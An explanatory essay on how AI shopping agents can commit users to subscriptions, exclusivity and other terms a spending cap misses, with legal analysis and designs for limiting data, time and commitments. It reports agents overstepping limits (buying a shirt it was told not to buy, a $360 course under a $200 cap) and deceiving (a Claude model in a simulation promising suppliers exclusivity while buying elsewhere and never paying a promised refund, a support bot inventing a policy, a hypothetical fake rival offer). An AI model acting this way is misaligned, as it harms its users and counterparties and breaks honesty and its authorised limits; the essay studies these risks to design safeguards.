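An agent can commit its user to future payments at a checkout that charges nothing. This usually happens through a free trial, which becomes a paid subscription the next month unless somebody cancels it. Other terms may bind the user without ever leading to a payment. An exclusivity clause stops a firm from buying elsewhere, an arbitration clause sends future disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and a promised delivery date obliges the user to have the goods ready by then.

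Counterparties may offer a discount or a free month to get these terms. A spending limit doesn't show that the user agreed to any of them. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of someone who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000, which approves a budget but not every choice the agent makes. The article describes a new open standard that records the terms an agent accepts before buying and pauses riskier choices until a person approves them. The record could help either side in a dispute, including the counterparty if it shows that the agent accepted the term the user objects to.

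### A free month and a $360 debt

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a Spanish course and caps its spending at $200. A language school offers a free first month, followed by a minimum term of twelve months at $30 a month. The agent signs up and pays $0 at checkout. The user now owes 12 × $30 = $360, almost twice the cap.

The table shows how AP2's ten constraints would treat that checkout. The last column shows how each constraint alone would treat later charges if the school had to present each charge under the same mandate.

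| Constraint | The $0 checkout | A later $30 charge under the same mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range, $0 to $200 | Passes | Passes |
| Budget, $200 in total | Passes and adds $0 | Passes six times, then fails |
| Agent recurrence, one use | Passes | Fails |
| Allowed payees, payment instruments and payment initiators | Passes if the school, card and payment firm are on the lists | Passes if they are the same as before |
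| Execution date, this week | Passes | Fails |
| Reference | Passes | Passes if the charge belongs to an order under the same checkout mandate |
| Allowed merchants | Passes if the school is on the list | Passes |
| Line items | Passes if the course's product code is on the list | Passes if the new order contains only that course |

Several constraints would stop the later charges, but only if a verifier saw those charges. AP2's budget counts only payments that have a closed mandate, which the agent signs for each order. If the school invoices the user or charges a card number it already holds, there is no closed mandate, and nobody checks the charge against the constraints.

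Two settings could stop the agent at the free checkout. A minimum payment of one cent would block the order, but it would also block every harmless free trial. The line items constraint in AP2 would be more precise. It would reject the twelve-month plan if the school gave that plan its own product code and the user had allowed only a monthly plan. If both plans shared a code, the order would pass.

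Version 0.2 of AP2 has no constraint for refundability. *The Next AI Frontier*, a guide the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote soon after the protocol's launch, does list refundability among the things a user can specify, along with a price limit and preferred merchants.

Blocking a charge also doesn't cancel what the user owes under the contract. After six payments totaling $180, a $200 budget would block the seventh, but the user would still owe the school the remaining $180. The school could then add late fees or sell the debt to a collector.

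The user has lost some freedom as well as $360. If another school starts offering an equally good course for $20 a month after the third payment, the minimum term prevents the user from switching and saving $10 a month for the remaining nine months, or $90 in total.

### When an agent's acceptance binds its user

Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions (Massachusetts Legislature, *Section 14*). An agent can also form a contract with a person. According to the Act's official comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

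Under Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), the user can't object to the contract just because no human read it. Ordinary law governs any other objections, so the user could still argue that the school hid the minimum term or lied about it. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* also lists the federal E-SIGN Act and the Uniform Commercial Code as relevant. These matter most in New York, the only state that hasn't adopted UETA.

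Companies sometimes fail to show that their terms bind a customer. *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* (Goldman, 2026) describes one such loss, in a case over the chatbot Grok, as embarrassing for the company. In *Rose v. SpaceXAI*, decided in October, other customers complained that deceptive automatic renewals had tricked them into expensive Grok subscriptions, and the company invoked an arbitration clause. US courts generally decide whether a contract exists before sending a dispute to arbitration, so terms a customer never read can determine whether a complaint about renewals gets to court.

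In disputes over what human customers agreed to, courts often ask whether a reasonable person would have noticed a link to the terms. Agents could make this question harder. A language model may read every word on the page, including gray text that a person would overlook, so a company could argue that the agent had clearer notice of the terms than any human customer. The user could reply that the agent never told them about the terms.

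Outside the United States, the main legal template is the Model Law on Automated Contracting from UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law. UNCITRAL adopted it in July 2024 for international contracts, including those that use AI (UN Information Service, 2024). It has legal force only where a country enacts it.

Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The user can't avoid this just because the result was unexpected. Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

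For the Spanish course, the user would have to meet both conditions. A twelve-month commitment may well be unexpected when the user asked for a course under $200. But the school doesn't automatically know what the user asked for, and if it displayed the minimum term prominently, it could reasonably assume that the user accepted it. The defense also applies only "unless otherwise agreed", so the school could try to exclude it in the same contract that sets the twelve-month minimum.

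More specific rules for consumers and businesses are being developed. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, note that the European Law Institute adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. Their own model terms for businesses are still a working draft that the institute hasn't approved.

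### An agent or a tool?

Lawyers disagree about whether calling an AI system an "agent" should have any legal significance. When a human agent signs a contract, the first question in a dispute is usually whether the agent had authority to sign it. Davis Wright Tremaine's example of express authority is an instruction to buy two Bon Jovi tickets for next Saturday at up to $400 each. A standing order for the usual groceries gives implied authority, because the agent must use some discretion to carry it out.

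Under this approach, the user in the Spanish course example can reasonably argue that the agent exceeded its authority, because it was told to spend no more than $200 and committed to $360. The argument could still fail if the user had led the school to believe that the agent had wider authority.

The legal scholar Deborah DeMott rejects the comparison. She was the sole reporter for the American Law Institute's current restatement of agency law, a widely used summary of the rules. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) explains that DeMott regards an AI agent as an instrument that its developer creates and its user deploys, and not as the legal agent of either, however independently it operates. On this view, a $360 contract would look more like a purchase by a program that malfunctioned than one by an employee who ignored instructions. The user could still claim mistake or deception but might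 lose the argument about authority.

When Davis Wright Tremaine wrote its guide, courts had not yet applied agency law to autonomous AI. The Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, came close to the issue on August 4, 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI assistant shops on Amazon's site for its users. Amazon had won an order keeping the assistant out under laws against unauthorized computer access. The court called the assistant a tool, however advanced, and canceled the order because it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

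That reasoning fits DeMott's view, but it doesn't settle who is bound by a contract. The judges limited their holding to access under the computer-crime statute and declined to create a new legal regime for AI agents, according to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case on August 18, FindLaw (2026) reports. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users, since Amazon might now pursue them instead.

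### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known early case concerns a statement by a firm's chatbot rather than a contract it signed. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot said that travelers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Air Canada refused the refund because its actual policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

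In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another.

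The Air Canada decision doesn't bind courts, and it rested on negligent misrepresentation, a rule about careless statements that other people rely on. It didn't treat the chatbot's answer as a contract. The decision is good evidence that a firm can't treat its software as a separate person. It is weaker evidence about a consumer's shopping agent, because Air Canada owed its customers reasonable care in describing its fares, and a person buying a chair may not owe the shop the same care.

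The risk is greater for a firm whose agent sells things. If a bakery's agent promises a couple a wedding cake by Saturday, they may rely on the promise and turn down another bakery. No payment limit would apply, because the couple is paying the bakery.

### Promises that can't all be kept

Suppose the bakery can make 50 cakes on a Saturday, and its agent compares each new order only with that number. If eight customers order ten cakes each, the agent accepts every order. The bakery has then promised 80 cakes and has to disappoint at least three customers. An agent that kept a running total of promised cakes would accept an order only if the new total was at most 50, so it would stop after five orders.

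The bakery's agent added wrongly, but an agent can also accumulate contracts through a preference cycle. Suppose the three mobile plans each cost nothing to join and $30 a month for at least a year. The agent signs up for plan A, then switches to B and then to C, without counting the cost of the contracts it leaves behind. The user now has three contracts costing $1,080 for the year, but only one phone to use them with. Two of the contracts, costing $720, are useless, though each checkout came to $0.

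The minimum terms don't stop this agent, because it ignores them. An agent that counted the old contracts would probably refuse the first switch, even if it still preferred plan B.

Inconsistent exchange rates can waste a commitment too. Suppose a café's agent promises to buy coffee from only one supplier in return for $200 off the year's bill. The agent then buys a batch from another supplier to save $50, which triggers a $300 penalty for breaking the contract. The café ends up $50 worse off than if the agent had done neither. It would have saved $200 if the agent had kept the promise, or $50 if the agent had bought the other batch without making the promise.

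Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, reported in February 2026 on a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending machine business for a year. The model repeatedly promised suppliers exclusivity to get better prices while buying from others. It also promised a customer a refund for an expired product and never paid it.

The model had instructions to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, so its behavior looks more like deliberate deception than contradictory preferences. The behavior still shows that an agent can treat a promise as a free way to save money. A year-long simulation also gives an agent little reason to protect relationships that would benefit it later.

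An agent can make impossible promises without planning to profit from them. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, a Claude model running a real shop in the company's office told customers it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Nobody lost much, but a customer who had waited for the delivery would have lost time.

These two cases involved particular models under particular instructions, so they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users' agents make conflicting promises. There seem to be no published figures on that.

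### Where cancellation helps

Some of these commitments are easy to undo. Consumers in the European Union can generally withdraw from an online contract within 14 days without giving a reason. A user who noticed the Spanish course in time could cancel the whole $360 commitment.

But the 14 days would run out before the free month did, so a user who learned about the course from a card statement would be too late to withdraw. In a 2023 case about the tutoring company Sofatutor, the EU's Court of Justice decided that customers get a second chance to withdraw when a free trial becomes a paid subscription, unless the company clearly told them about the price at the start. It is unclear whether telling a customer's agent would be enough.

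American law gives online shoppers no general right to cancel a purchase because they changed their minds. A federal law on online subscriptions requires sellers to disclose the terms, get informed consent before charging and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. A user could challenge the charges if the school had hidden the minimum term, but would have a weaker case if the agent had read and accepted a clear notice.

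The right to undo errors under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act may not help much either. It covers mistakes that a person makes while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, such as typing 10 instead of 1 on a shop's website. When the user's own agent makes the mistake, the user may have to rely on general contract law. Even where the right applies, the person has to report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it, so taking even one Spanish lesson could be enough to lose the right.

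Asking a bank for a refund may sometimes be more useful than going to court. As Davis Wright Tremaine explains, US law typically limits a consumer's liability for unauthorized charges to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card, if the consumer gives the bank adequate notice. Whether this protects the user in the Spanish course example depends on whether the charge was unauthorized, and therefore on the agent's authority. Even if the bank refunds the money, the school may still claim it under the contract.

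Firms usually get less protection than consumers. A café can't use the EU's 14-day right of withdrawal to cancel a contract to buy coffee, and canceling a promise to a customer may itself be a breach. Canceling also takes somebody's time, and an agent that cancels freely can damage its user's reputation.

### What a bad reputation costs

A good reputation gets a user better terms, such as a room without a deposit or a refund without questions. An agent can lose these terms without spending anything. Suppose an agent makes ten cancellations in an hour at the Alder, a hotel, which then stops letting the user cancel for free. If the user has to cancel two $150 nights there each year, the change costs $300 a year. The user pays this on bookings made months after the agent's cancellations.

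Haggling in bad faith can have a similar delayed cost. An agent might invent a rival offer to get $10 off a chair. If the seller finds out, it may ignore a genuine rival offer next time that would otherwise have led to a $30 discount. Anyone who checked only the payment would consider the first negotiation a success.

An agent that speaks in its user's name can do damage that is harder to measure in money. It may post a false, insulting review of a shop the user likes, or send an aggressive email to a colleague who assumes the user wrote it. The user can apologize, but usually can't find everyone who read the message.

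In April 2025, some customers of Cursor, a program for writing code, found that using a second device logged them out of the first. The company's AI support bot told a customer that this was a new policy, but no such policy existed. Customers complained publicly, and some announced that they were canceling, before the company explained the error and apologized. The case does not show how many customers left because of the bot, and the logouts had already annoyed them.

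Ratings show new counterparties how a seller has behaved in the past, which affects how much they will pay. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) sold matched lots of vintage postcards through an established seller's account and through new accounts run by the same person. Buyers were willing to pay the established seller 8.1% more. At that rate, a firm with $10,000 a year in sales would take in about $750 less if an AI agent got its account banned and the firm had to start again under a new name.

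The figure comes from human buyers and one kind of product, so it is only a rough guide. New sellers with a little negative feedback did not get significantly lower prices than new sellers with none, which suggests that losing a long record can reduce a seller's prices more than a few bad ratings on a new account. The experiment measured sellers' reputations, whereas most users of shopping agents are buyers. Shops often keep their assessments of buyers private, so a customer whose returns start taking longer may never learn why.

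Account bans can cause sudden and lasting losses. The Ninth Circuit noted that its ruling didn't prevent Amazon from regulating access through the terms it sets for its users. Amazon had made clear that it didn't want Perplexity's assistant on its site. If Amazon's terms prohibit an agent, a user who sends one anyway risks losing the account, along with its order history and any digital purchases tied to it. Goldman worries that people could break such terms by accident if every website has its own rules about agents.

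Merchants may also blame the wrong user. A merchant that can't tell whose agent canceled ten bookings may block every customer who uses the same software. Davis Wright Tremaine expects merchants to turn away agents they can't identify, using the tools that already block bots. It describes several systems for recognizing trusted agents, including one from Mastercard that links an agent to a consumer's account. Such a link would let a careful user avoid being punished for somebody else's agent, but it would also make it easier for merchants to hold a careless agent's record against its user.

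There is less evidence on these losses than on personal data or computing power. No published experiment appears to have measured how much worse counterparties treat a user when they remember the agent's canceled orders and broken promises. No one seems to have counted how many people have lost accounts because of something an agent did, either. The $300 hotel loss therefore illustrates how the damage could build up, but nobody knows whether a typical user would lose more or less.

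## Limits on resources other than money

A cap on money works because an agent can't move the money by itself. Before a shop receives $189 for an air purifier, a credential provider has to release a payment token. The provider can compare the amount with the mandate and refuse to release the token, and it gains little by letting a forbidden payment through.

The cap fails if the agent has another way to pay. According to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), people commonly share their own passwords with agents. An agent that logs in to a shop as the user could pay with a card stored there, and nobody would compare the payment with a mandate. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one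 anyway, using access that the user approved weeks earlier. The shop sees valid access, and only the agent's provider has a record of the instruction. To enforce a limit, somebody has to know about it, control the transfer and have no reason to ignore it.

### Who could refuse

For most of the other six resources, nobody is in that position yet. The table shows who could be.

| Resource | Who could stop the loss | What they would miss |
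|---|---|---|
| Time | The host (the company whose computers run the agent) can end a search | The afternoon the user spends returning the wrong purifier |
| Computing power | The host can stop the agent between steps | Whether the next step is worth its cost |
| Attention | The program that displays prompts can hold some back | Whether the user reads the rest |
| Personal data | A program that stores the user's details can decline to fill in a form | What the agent's clicks reveal, and what the shop does with the data |
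| Commitments | A program that signs orders for the user can withhold the signature | Terms that the order leaves out, and promises the agent makes in conversation |
| Reputation | A booking site can limit cancellations on its own pages | What every other merchant remembers |

Computing power is the resource most like money. An agent can't run without its host, which already counts its tokens and can easily enforce a limit the user chooses.

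Personal data is much harder to protect. Payments go through a credential provider between the agent and the shop, but there is usually no intermediary when an agent discloses data, and the shop has no reason to refuse a phone number. The check therefore has to happen on the user's side, before the agent submits the form.

Nobody can meter reputation, because losing it involves no measurable transfer. The agent's maker could instead limit certain actions, for example by allowing two cancellations a week and no reviews without approval. The weekly limit would have prevented most of the hotel agent's cancellations, but it would count a cancellation at a small guesthouse the same as one at a hotel chain.

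### A separate limit for each resource

In the simplest design, each resource has its own limit, and ordinary code checks each action before the agent takes it. If the agent has used *u*ᵢ of resource *i*, the action is expected to use another *c*ᵢ and the limit is *B*ᵢ, the code allows the action only if *u*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ ≤ *B*ᵢ for every resource.

Suppose the user limits the hotel agent to ten minutes and 50,000 tokens. Each swap takes two minutes and 4,000 tokens, so the time limit stops the agent after five swaps, when it has used 20,000 tokens. The limit works even though the swaps are free and nobody has noticed that the agent's preferences form a cycle.

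The code has to check that there is enough time for a whole swap before the agent begins it. If the host just stopped the agent when its time ran out, the agent might have canceled the Alder but not yet booked the Birch, and the user would have no room. For the same reason, a buying agent should keep some computing power in reserve to finish or cancel an order.

Separate limits cap losses, but they don't make the agent use its allowance well. If a user lets the agent share their phone number with one shop, the agent could sell the number there for $2, pay $10 to withhold it elsewhere, and lose the user $8 while staying within the limit.

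### Lists of allowed data

A language model can't type a phone number it has never seen. One design uses this fact to control disclosures:

1. The user's details go into a store that the model can't read. The model sees only labels, such as "phone" and "home address".
2. The user approves a list of which recipients may have each detail and for what purpose. A courier might get the phone number for a delivery, while no shop gets the birth date.
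3. When a form asks for a detail, the model sends the label and the shop's name to a program.
4. The program looks them up on the list. It either fills in the detail itself or refuses, and it records which kind of detail went where.

If a sales page persuades the model to hand over the number to a shop that isn't on the list, the program still blocks the release, because it doesn't read sales pages. The program can also restrict combinations of data. If a birth date, a postal code and an employer's name together identify the user, it can release any two and withhold the third, even when the requests come from three different shops.

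The design protects only what the agent can't find elsewhere. NIST warns about the common practice of running an agent on the user's computer with their account, which gives it broad access. Such an agent could read the phone number in an old email signature. NIST suggests confining local agents to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where they can reach only what they need.

The agent could also ask the user for the number. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools, includes a feature for requesting more information from the user during a task. NIST notes that someone could use this feature to obtain passwords or other sensitive information, and the protocol warns against that use. If the user types the number into the chat, the model has it, and the list no longer controls where it goes.

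The list also can't hide facts that the task itself reveals, such as the diabetes behind a search for glucose test strips.

### Confirmation for some commitments

Asking the user to approve every order takes too much attention, but a program can sort orders by the kind of commitment they contain. It might let one-time purchases with free returns go through, and ask the user about automatic renewals, minimum terms, exclusivity and sales without refunds. Luitel similarly proposes that bank transfers and releases of medical records could require a fresh confirmation even within an approved task.

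In the Spanish course example, the checkout charges $0, but the program would multiply twelve months by $30, compare the $360 total with the $200 cap, and show the user the total and the minimum term before signing. The difficulty is getting the school to state the term in a field that a program can read. If the program treats a missing field as "no minimum term", schools have a reason to leave it out. Warning the user whenever the field is missing would mean a prompt for every shop with an old checkout.

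NIST mentions another approach that AI companies are developing, in which the user approves a "flight plan" for the agent's actions. For a shopping trip, the plan might list the shops, the details each may receive and the kinds of contract the agent may accept. The agent would then need further approval only to depart from the plan.

### One budget with fixed prices

The designs described so far limit each resource separately. Another option is to price each resource in dollars and deduct its use, along with any payments, from a single budget. If *m* is the payment, *q*ᵢ the amount of resource *i* that the agent uses and *p*ᵢ its price per unit, the combined cost is *m* + Σ*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ.

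This fixes the problem with the desk chair, where a $200 cap led the agent to give up a phone number that the user valued at $25. The chair costs $210 without the disclosure and $195 + $25 = $220 with it, so a combined budget of $215 allows only the better order. A budget of $200 would block both orders, so a combined budget usually has to be larger than the money cap it replaces. A budget of $250 would allow both, so the agent also has to use the prices when choosing between orders, not only when checking the budget.

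An agent that follows a fixed price *p* for a disclosure can't have inconsistent exchange rates. It accepts a discount for the number only if the discount is above *p*, and pays a fee to withhold it only if the fee is below *p*, so any discount it accepts is larger than any fee it pays. At a price of $5, the agent would refuse the $2 discount at one shop and disclose the number to avoid the $10 fee at the other, which leaves the user $8 better off.

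Fixed prices also limit the damage from a preference cycle. If the user values an hour at $20 and a million tokens cost $8, each hotel swap costs about 70 cents, so a $5 allowance would stop the agent after seven swaps. To prevent the cycle itself, the agent also needs a dollar score for each hotel. It would then switch only if the new hotel's score was at least 70 cents higher, and it couldn't complete a cycle because the changes in score around one add up to zero.

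But a fixed price can be wrong. Suppose keeping the number private is worth $25 per shop to the user, and the agent prices it at $5. Each time a shop offers $15 for the number, the agent accepts and the user loses $10. Over 40 orders the user loses $400, far more than the inconsistent agent's $8, even though the agent's choices are all consistent. If the agent instead prices the number at $60, it would turn down a $40 discount, costing the user $15, or pay a $50 fee to protect something worth $25.

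Small errors matter less than this may suggest. If the true value is *v* and the discounts on offer are spread evenly between zero and *S*, with *v* and *p* both in that range, the average loss per offer is (*v* − *p*)²/(2*S*). With discounts of up to $50, a price that is $10 too low loses $1 per offer on average, and doubling the error to $20 quadruples the loss to $4.

That calculation assumes the discounts don't depend on the agent's price. A shop that discovered the $5 price could offer a $6 discount every time, and the user would lose $19 on each order. Whoever chooses the default price therefore has a lot of influence, and an agent's maker that earns a commission on sales has a reason to set a low price for its users' data.

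A single price per resource is also too crude for some resources. A phone number is safer with a courier than with a data broker, and a ten-minute wait is worse outside a station than at home. More detailed prices would help, but the user would have to set them. Some losses shouldn't have a price, at least in an automatic system, because a combined budget would let the agent give away a medical record for a large enough discount. It makes more sense to price small, frequent losses and prohibit rare, irreversible ones.

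### Can an agent learn the prices?

Computer scientists have studied how to choose under several limits at once. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, someone chooses repeatedly among options without knowing how much reward each one gives. In 2013, Ashwinkumar Badanidiyuru, Robert Kleinberg and Aleksandrs Slivkins added limited resources to this problem and called the result "bandits with knapsacks". Each choice brings a reward and uses up some of each resource, and the choosing stops when any resource runs out.

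Suppose an agent has 20 purchases to make, and the user allows it ten prompts and ten disclosures of an email address. On each purchase, the agent can save $3 by either asking the user about it, which uses one prompt, or giving the shop the email address, which uses one disclosure. An agent that always asks has to stop after ten purchases, having saved $30, while an agent that alternates saves $60. With two limited resources, the best mixture of options can achieve up to twice as much as the best single option, and with six, up to six times as much.

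One of their algorithms gives each resource a shadow price that rises as the agent uses it. In each round, the agent picks the option with the highest estimated reward relative to the total shadow price of the resources it would use. If an agent had used eight prompts and two disclosures, the shadow price of prompts would be high, and the agent would start sharing the email address instead. The agent learns these prices from its own consumption, so nobody has to set them.

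However, the prices measure how scarce a resource is under the limit, not how much the user values it. The model gives no credit for resources left over at the end. That is reasonable for a prepaid allowance of tokens but wrong for personal data, because a user who permits ten disclosures would still prefer none. Correcting this requires subtracting the harm of each disclosure from its reward, so somebody has to set a price after all. And because the learned prices change over time, the agent might sell an email address cheaply in March and pay to protect it in May, an inconsistency that fixed prices remove.

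The guarantees also need large budgets. With *m* options and a budget of *B* for each resource, one part of the possible shortfall is about √(*m*/*B*) of the best achievable result, ignoring constants and logarithms. With four options, this is 10% for budgets of 400 but 100% for a budget of four prompts, in which case no result is guaranteed.

A merchant that adapts to the agent creates another difficulty, because the original guarantees assume that each option's results follow the same pattern throughout. In 2019, Nicole Immorlica, Karthik Abinav Sankararaman, Robert Schapire and Slivkins studied the problem without that assumption. They proved that an algorithm can then guarantee only a fraction of the best result, and that this fraction shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

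### Why a privacy budget doesn't fit a phone number

Differential privacy is a well-known way to budget privacy. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. A method satisfies it with parameter ε if changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any published result by at most *e*^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy.

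Suppose each person answering a sensitive yes-or-no question has a random one-in-four chance of lying. Someone whose true answer is yes is then three times as likely to say "yes" as someone whose true answer is no, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. A researcher can still estimate the overall share of true yeses, because the rate of lying is known and chance variation mostly averages out over a large group. A limit on personal data needs a measure like ε, which adds up across separate answers, so a total budget of 2.2 would cover two such questions.

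An agent can't use differential privacy when it gives a shop the user's exact phone number. Differential privacy sets a budget, ε, that limits the ratio between the probabilities of the same output under different user data. The shop receives a particular number with probability 1 if it is the user's and 0 if it isn't. No finite ε allows that difference, so a single disclosure exceeds any budget.

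The agent could add randomness by sometimes giving a wrong number. There are ten billion ten-digit numbers. If the agent gave the right one 99% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one, with each equally likely, ε would be about 27.6. The right number would then be about a trillion times as likely to appear as any particular wrong one, so the randomness would provide almost no privacy. With ε at 1.1, the courier would get the right number about once in three billion deliveries.

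Differential privacy works when the recipient wants to know about a group and doesn't need to be right about any individual. For example, a company with a million users could spend a privacy budget on publishing how often shops ask for phone numbers. The method doesn't suit a courier, who needs to know one fact about one person.

A temporary forwarding number works better for the courier. It connects to the user's phone, and the forwarding company can disconnect it after the delivery. Because calls pass through the company, it can refuse later ones, much as a credential provider can refuse later payments. Forwarding works for phone numbers and email addresses, but not for a birth date or a medical history.

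### Adding constraints to the mandate

AP2 can be extended with new constraints. A ban on automatic renewals would be a suitable one, because the merchant could check the renewal field in its own order before completing the sale.

A check run by the merchant would be a poor way to enforce a ban on sharing phone numbers. The agent would already have typed the number into the order, so the merchant would have it even after rejecting the sale. The ban might still discourage honest merchants from asking for a number, because they would lose the sale, but a dishonest merchant could copy the number, delete it from the order and pass the check.

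A limit can also fail to carry over when one agent delegates a task to another. The specification in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol* does not cover passing mandates between shopping agents. If an agent asked a second agent to find a hotel, version 0.2 would not carry over the user's limits on time or data.

In *Verifiable Intent*, Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026) propose constraints that depend on conditions outside the purchase. In one of their examples, an order for shares has a valid mandate but shouldn't go ahead because the exchange has halted trading. Under their draft, submitted to the IETF, an outside party observes whether the market is open and signs a statement with a time limit. The verifier fetches and checks this statement before it checks the amount or the merchant. It must not rely on the agent's claims, and any failure ends the transaction.

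The draft defines the framework and refers to two types of constraint, one for the state of a market and one for the state of a wallet. Neither covers any of the six resources outside the spending cap, but a host could use the same method to sign a statement that an agent had used fewer than 300,000 tokens. This would be an odd way to limit computing, because an agent that exceeded the limit would already have used the tokens and would only be blocked from making the purchase.

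Under Verifiable Intent, the mandate format that the draft extends, a verifier must reject an open mandate that contains a constraint it doesn't recognize. This is the safe choice, since ignoring the constraint would give the agent more freedom than the user intended. But if a user adopted a new privacy constraint early, every shop that hadn't updated its software would reject their orders. The draft's May 2026 version was an independent submission, not an adopted standard, and it expired on November 12.

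### A record of the whole task

Luitel proposes setting limits before the agent reaches the checkout. In the shirt example, the agent's provider would turn the instruction into limits that other systems can read: search for 15 minutes, don't buy, and don't give another agent the power to buy. The user would approve these limits before the agent started, and the provider would then sign a record linking the user's account, the agent and the task.

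Every request would carry a random task number so that the shop, the payment service and the provider could later match their records. The shop would check the signed record at checkout and refuse the order. The user would get a plain-language receipt saying that the agent had searched three stores and tried to buy something without authorization.

The 15-minute limit makes this the only one of these proposals that directly restricts an agent's search time. But Luitel puts the main check at the point of payment, and a shop can't stop an agent from searching elsewhere after the 15 minutes are up, so the provider or the host would have to. The signed record would at least give them a limit to enforce and show afterward whether they had enforced it.

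The task number creates a privacy risk because companies can use it to connect a user's activity across several services. Luitel therefore wants it to be short-lived and visible only to companies involved in the task. The proposal is a design from an August 2026 article. No payment protocol has adopted all of it, but Luitel says AP2 provides some of its parts.

### Duties in law

The broadest legal limit proposed in the United States is in the June discussion draft of the Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a bill on consumer agents. An agent could collect, use or share its user's data only "as reasonably necessary" for the service the user requested, and couldn't use the data for advertising, profiling or sale. It would also have to avoid reasonably foreseeable harm to the user, act with ordinary care, and keep real-time records that the user could ask to see. No contract could waive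 these duties.

The duty to avoid foreseeable harm could cover all six resources. An agent that made ten cancellations an hour at one hotel, or signed three overlapping phone contracts, would have trouble showing ordinary care. But the duty wouldn't block an action in advance, as a verifier blocks a payment. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce the law afterward, by fining companies for each affected user or removing an agent's provider from a register, and the user would still have the three contracts. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill doesn't decide who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority.

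The draft covers agents that deal with platforms that have more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, so an order from an independent furniture shop might fall outside it. The draft would let those large platforms charge reasonable fees when an agent makes too many requests. Such fees could discourage pointless searching, because somebody would have to pay for some page views that are now free.

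U.S. Senate records show that Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026, and that it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending there. On October 1, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that an objection had blocked one of Warner's AI safety bills. That description fits S. 5051 less well than it fits a separate bill in the same package, on testing advanced models.

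The bill would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for delegating authority to agents, revoking it and recording what they do. NIST has already started related work. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project and asked for comments by April 2. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk in November. On October 27, NIST continued its series of posts on the subject with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

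The project is still being planned. The page for *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project of NCCoE, the NIST center in charge, summarizes the comments and invites more. A draft project description is still to come. Luitel points out that the proposed first phase covers agents working inside organizations and leaves public-facing and individual agents for later. Shopping agents are among those left for later.

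Some limits depend on proof of identity, although it doesn't itself limit what an agent gives away. A hotel can allow each customer two cancellations a week only if it can tell whose agent is canceling. NIST also recommends credentials that expire quickly and give access only to what a task requires. These credentials limit losses directly, because an agent can't leak a medical record it can't open.

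### What more limits would cost

Every new limit will sometimes block a good purchase. Suppose each one wrongly blocks 5% of them, independently of the others. A money cap alone would let 95% through. With six more limits, the share falls to 0.95⁷, or about 70%, so if a user attempts 20 good purchases a month, about six would fail. The number of failures could be lower, because one unusual order may break several limits at once. But each failure leads to a lost purchase, or to a new search or prompt that uses up resources the limits were supposed to protect.

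Frequent prompts make people less careful, so adding a confirmation for a minor risk can weaken the confirmation for a serious one. This is a good reason to enforce limits on data and computing silently wherever possible, and to save prompts for long contracts and other decisions that only the user can make.

The opposite objection is that anything left off the list is still unprotected, and the agent may now use more of it, as it used the phone number when the chair cost more than the cap. Suppose the user forbids the agent to share their number, and the shop offers $15 off for any working number. An agent with access to the user's contacts could enter a friend's number without breaking the rule, and the friend would get the calls.

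For personal data, a program can close this gap by refusing to share any detail that the user hasn't expressly allowed. The shop wouldn't get the friend's number, because it isn't on the list. But the same rule would block a delivery if the courier needed a gate code that nobody thought to list, so better protection against forgotten items also means more refusals. A similar default could work for contracts, where the agent would reject any term it can't match to an approved type.

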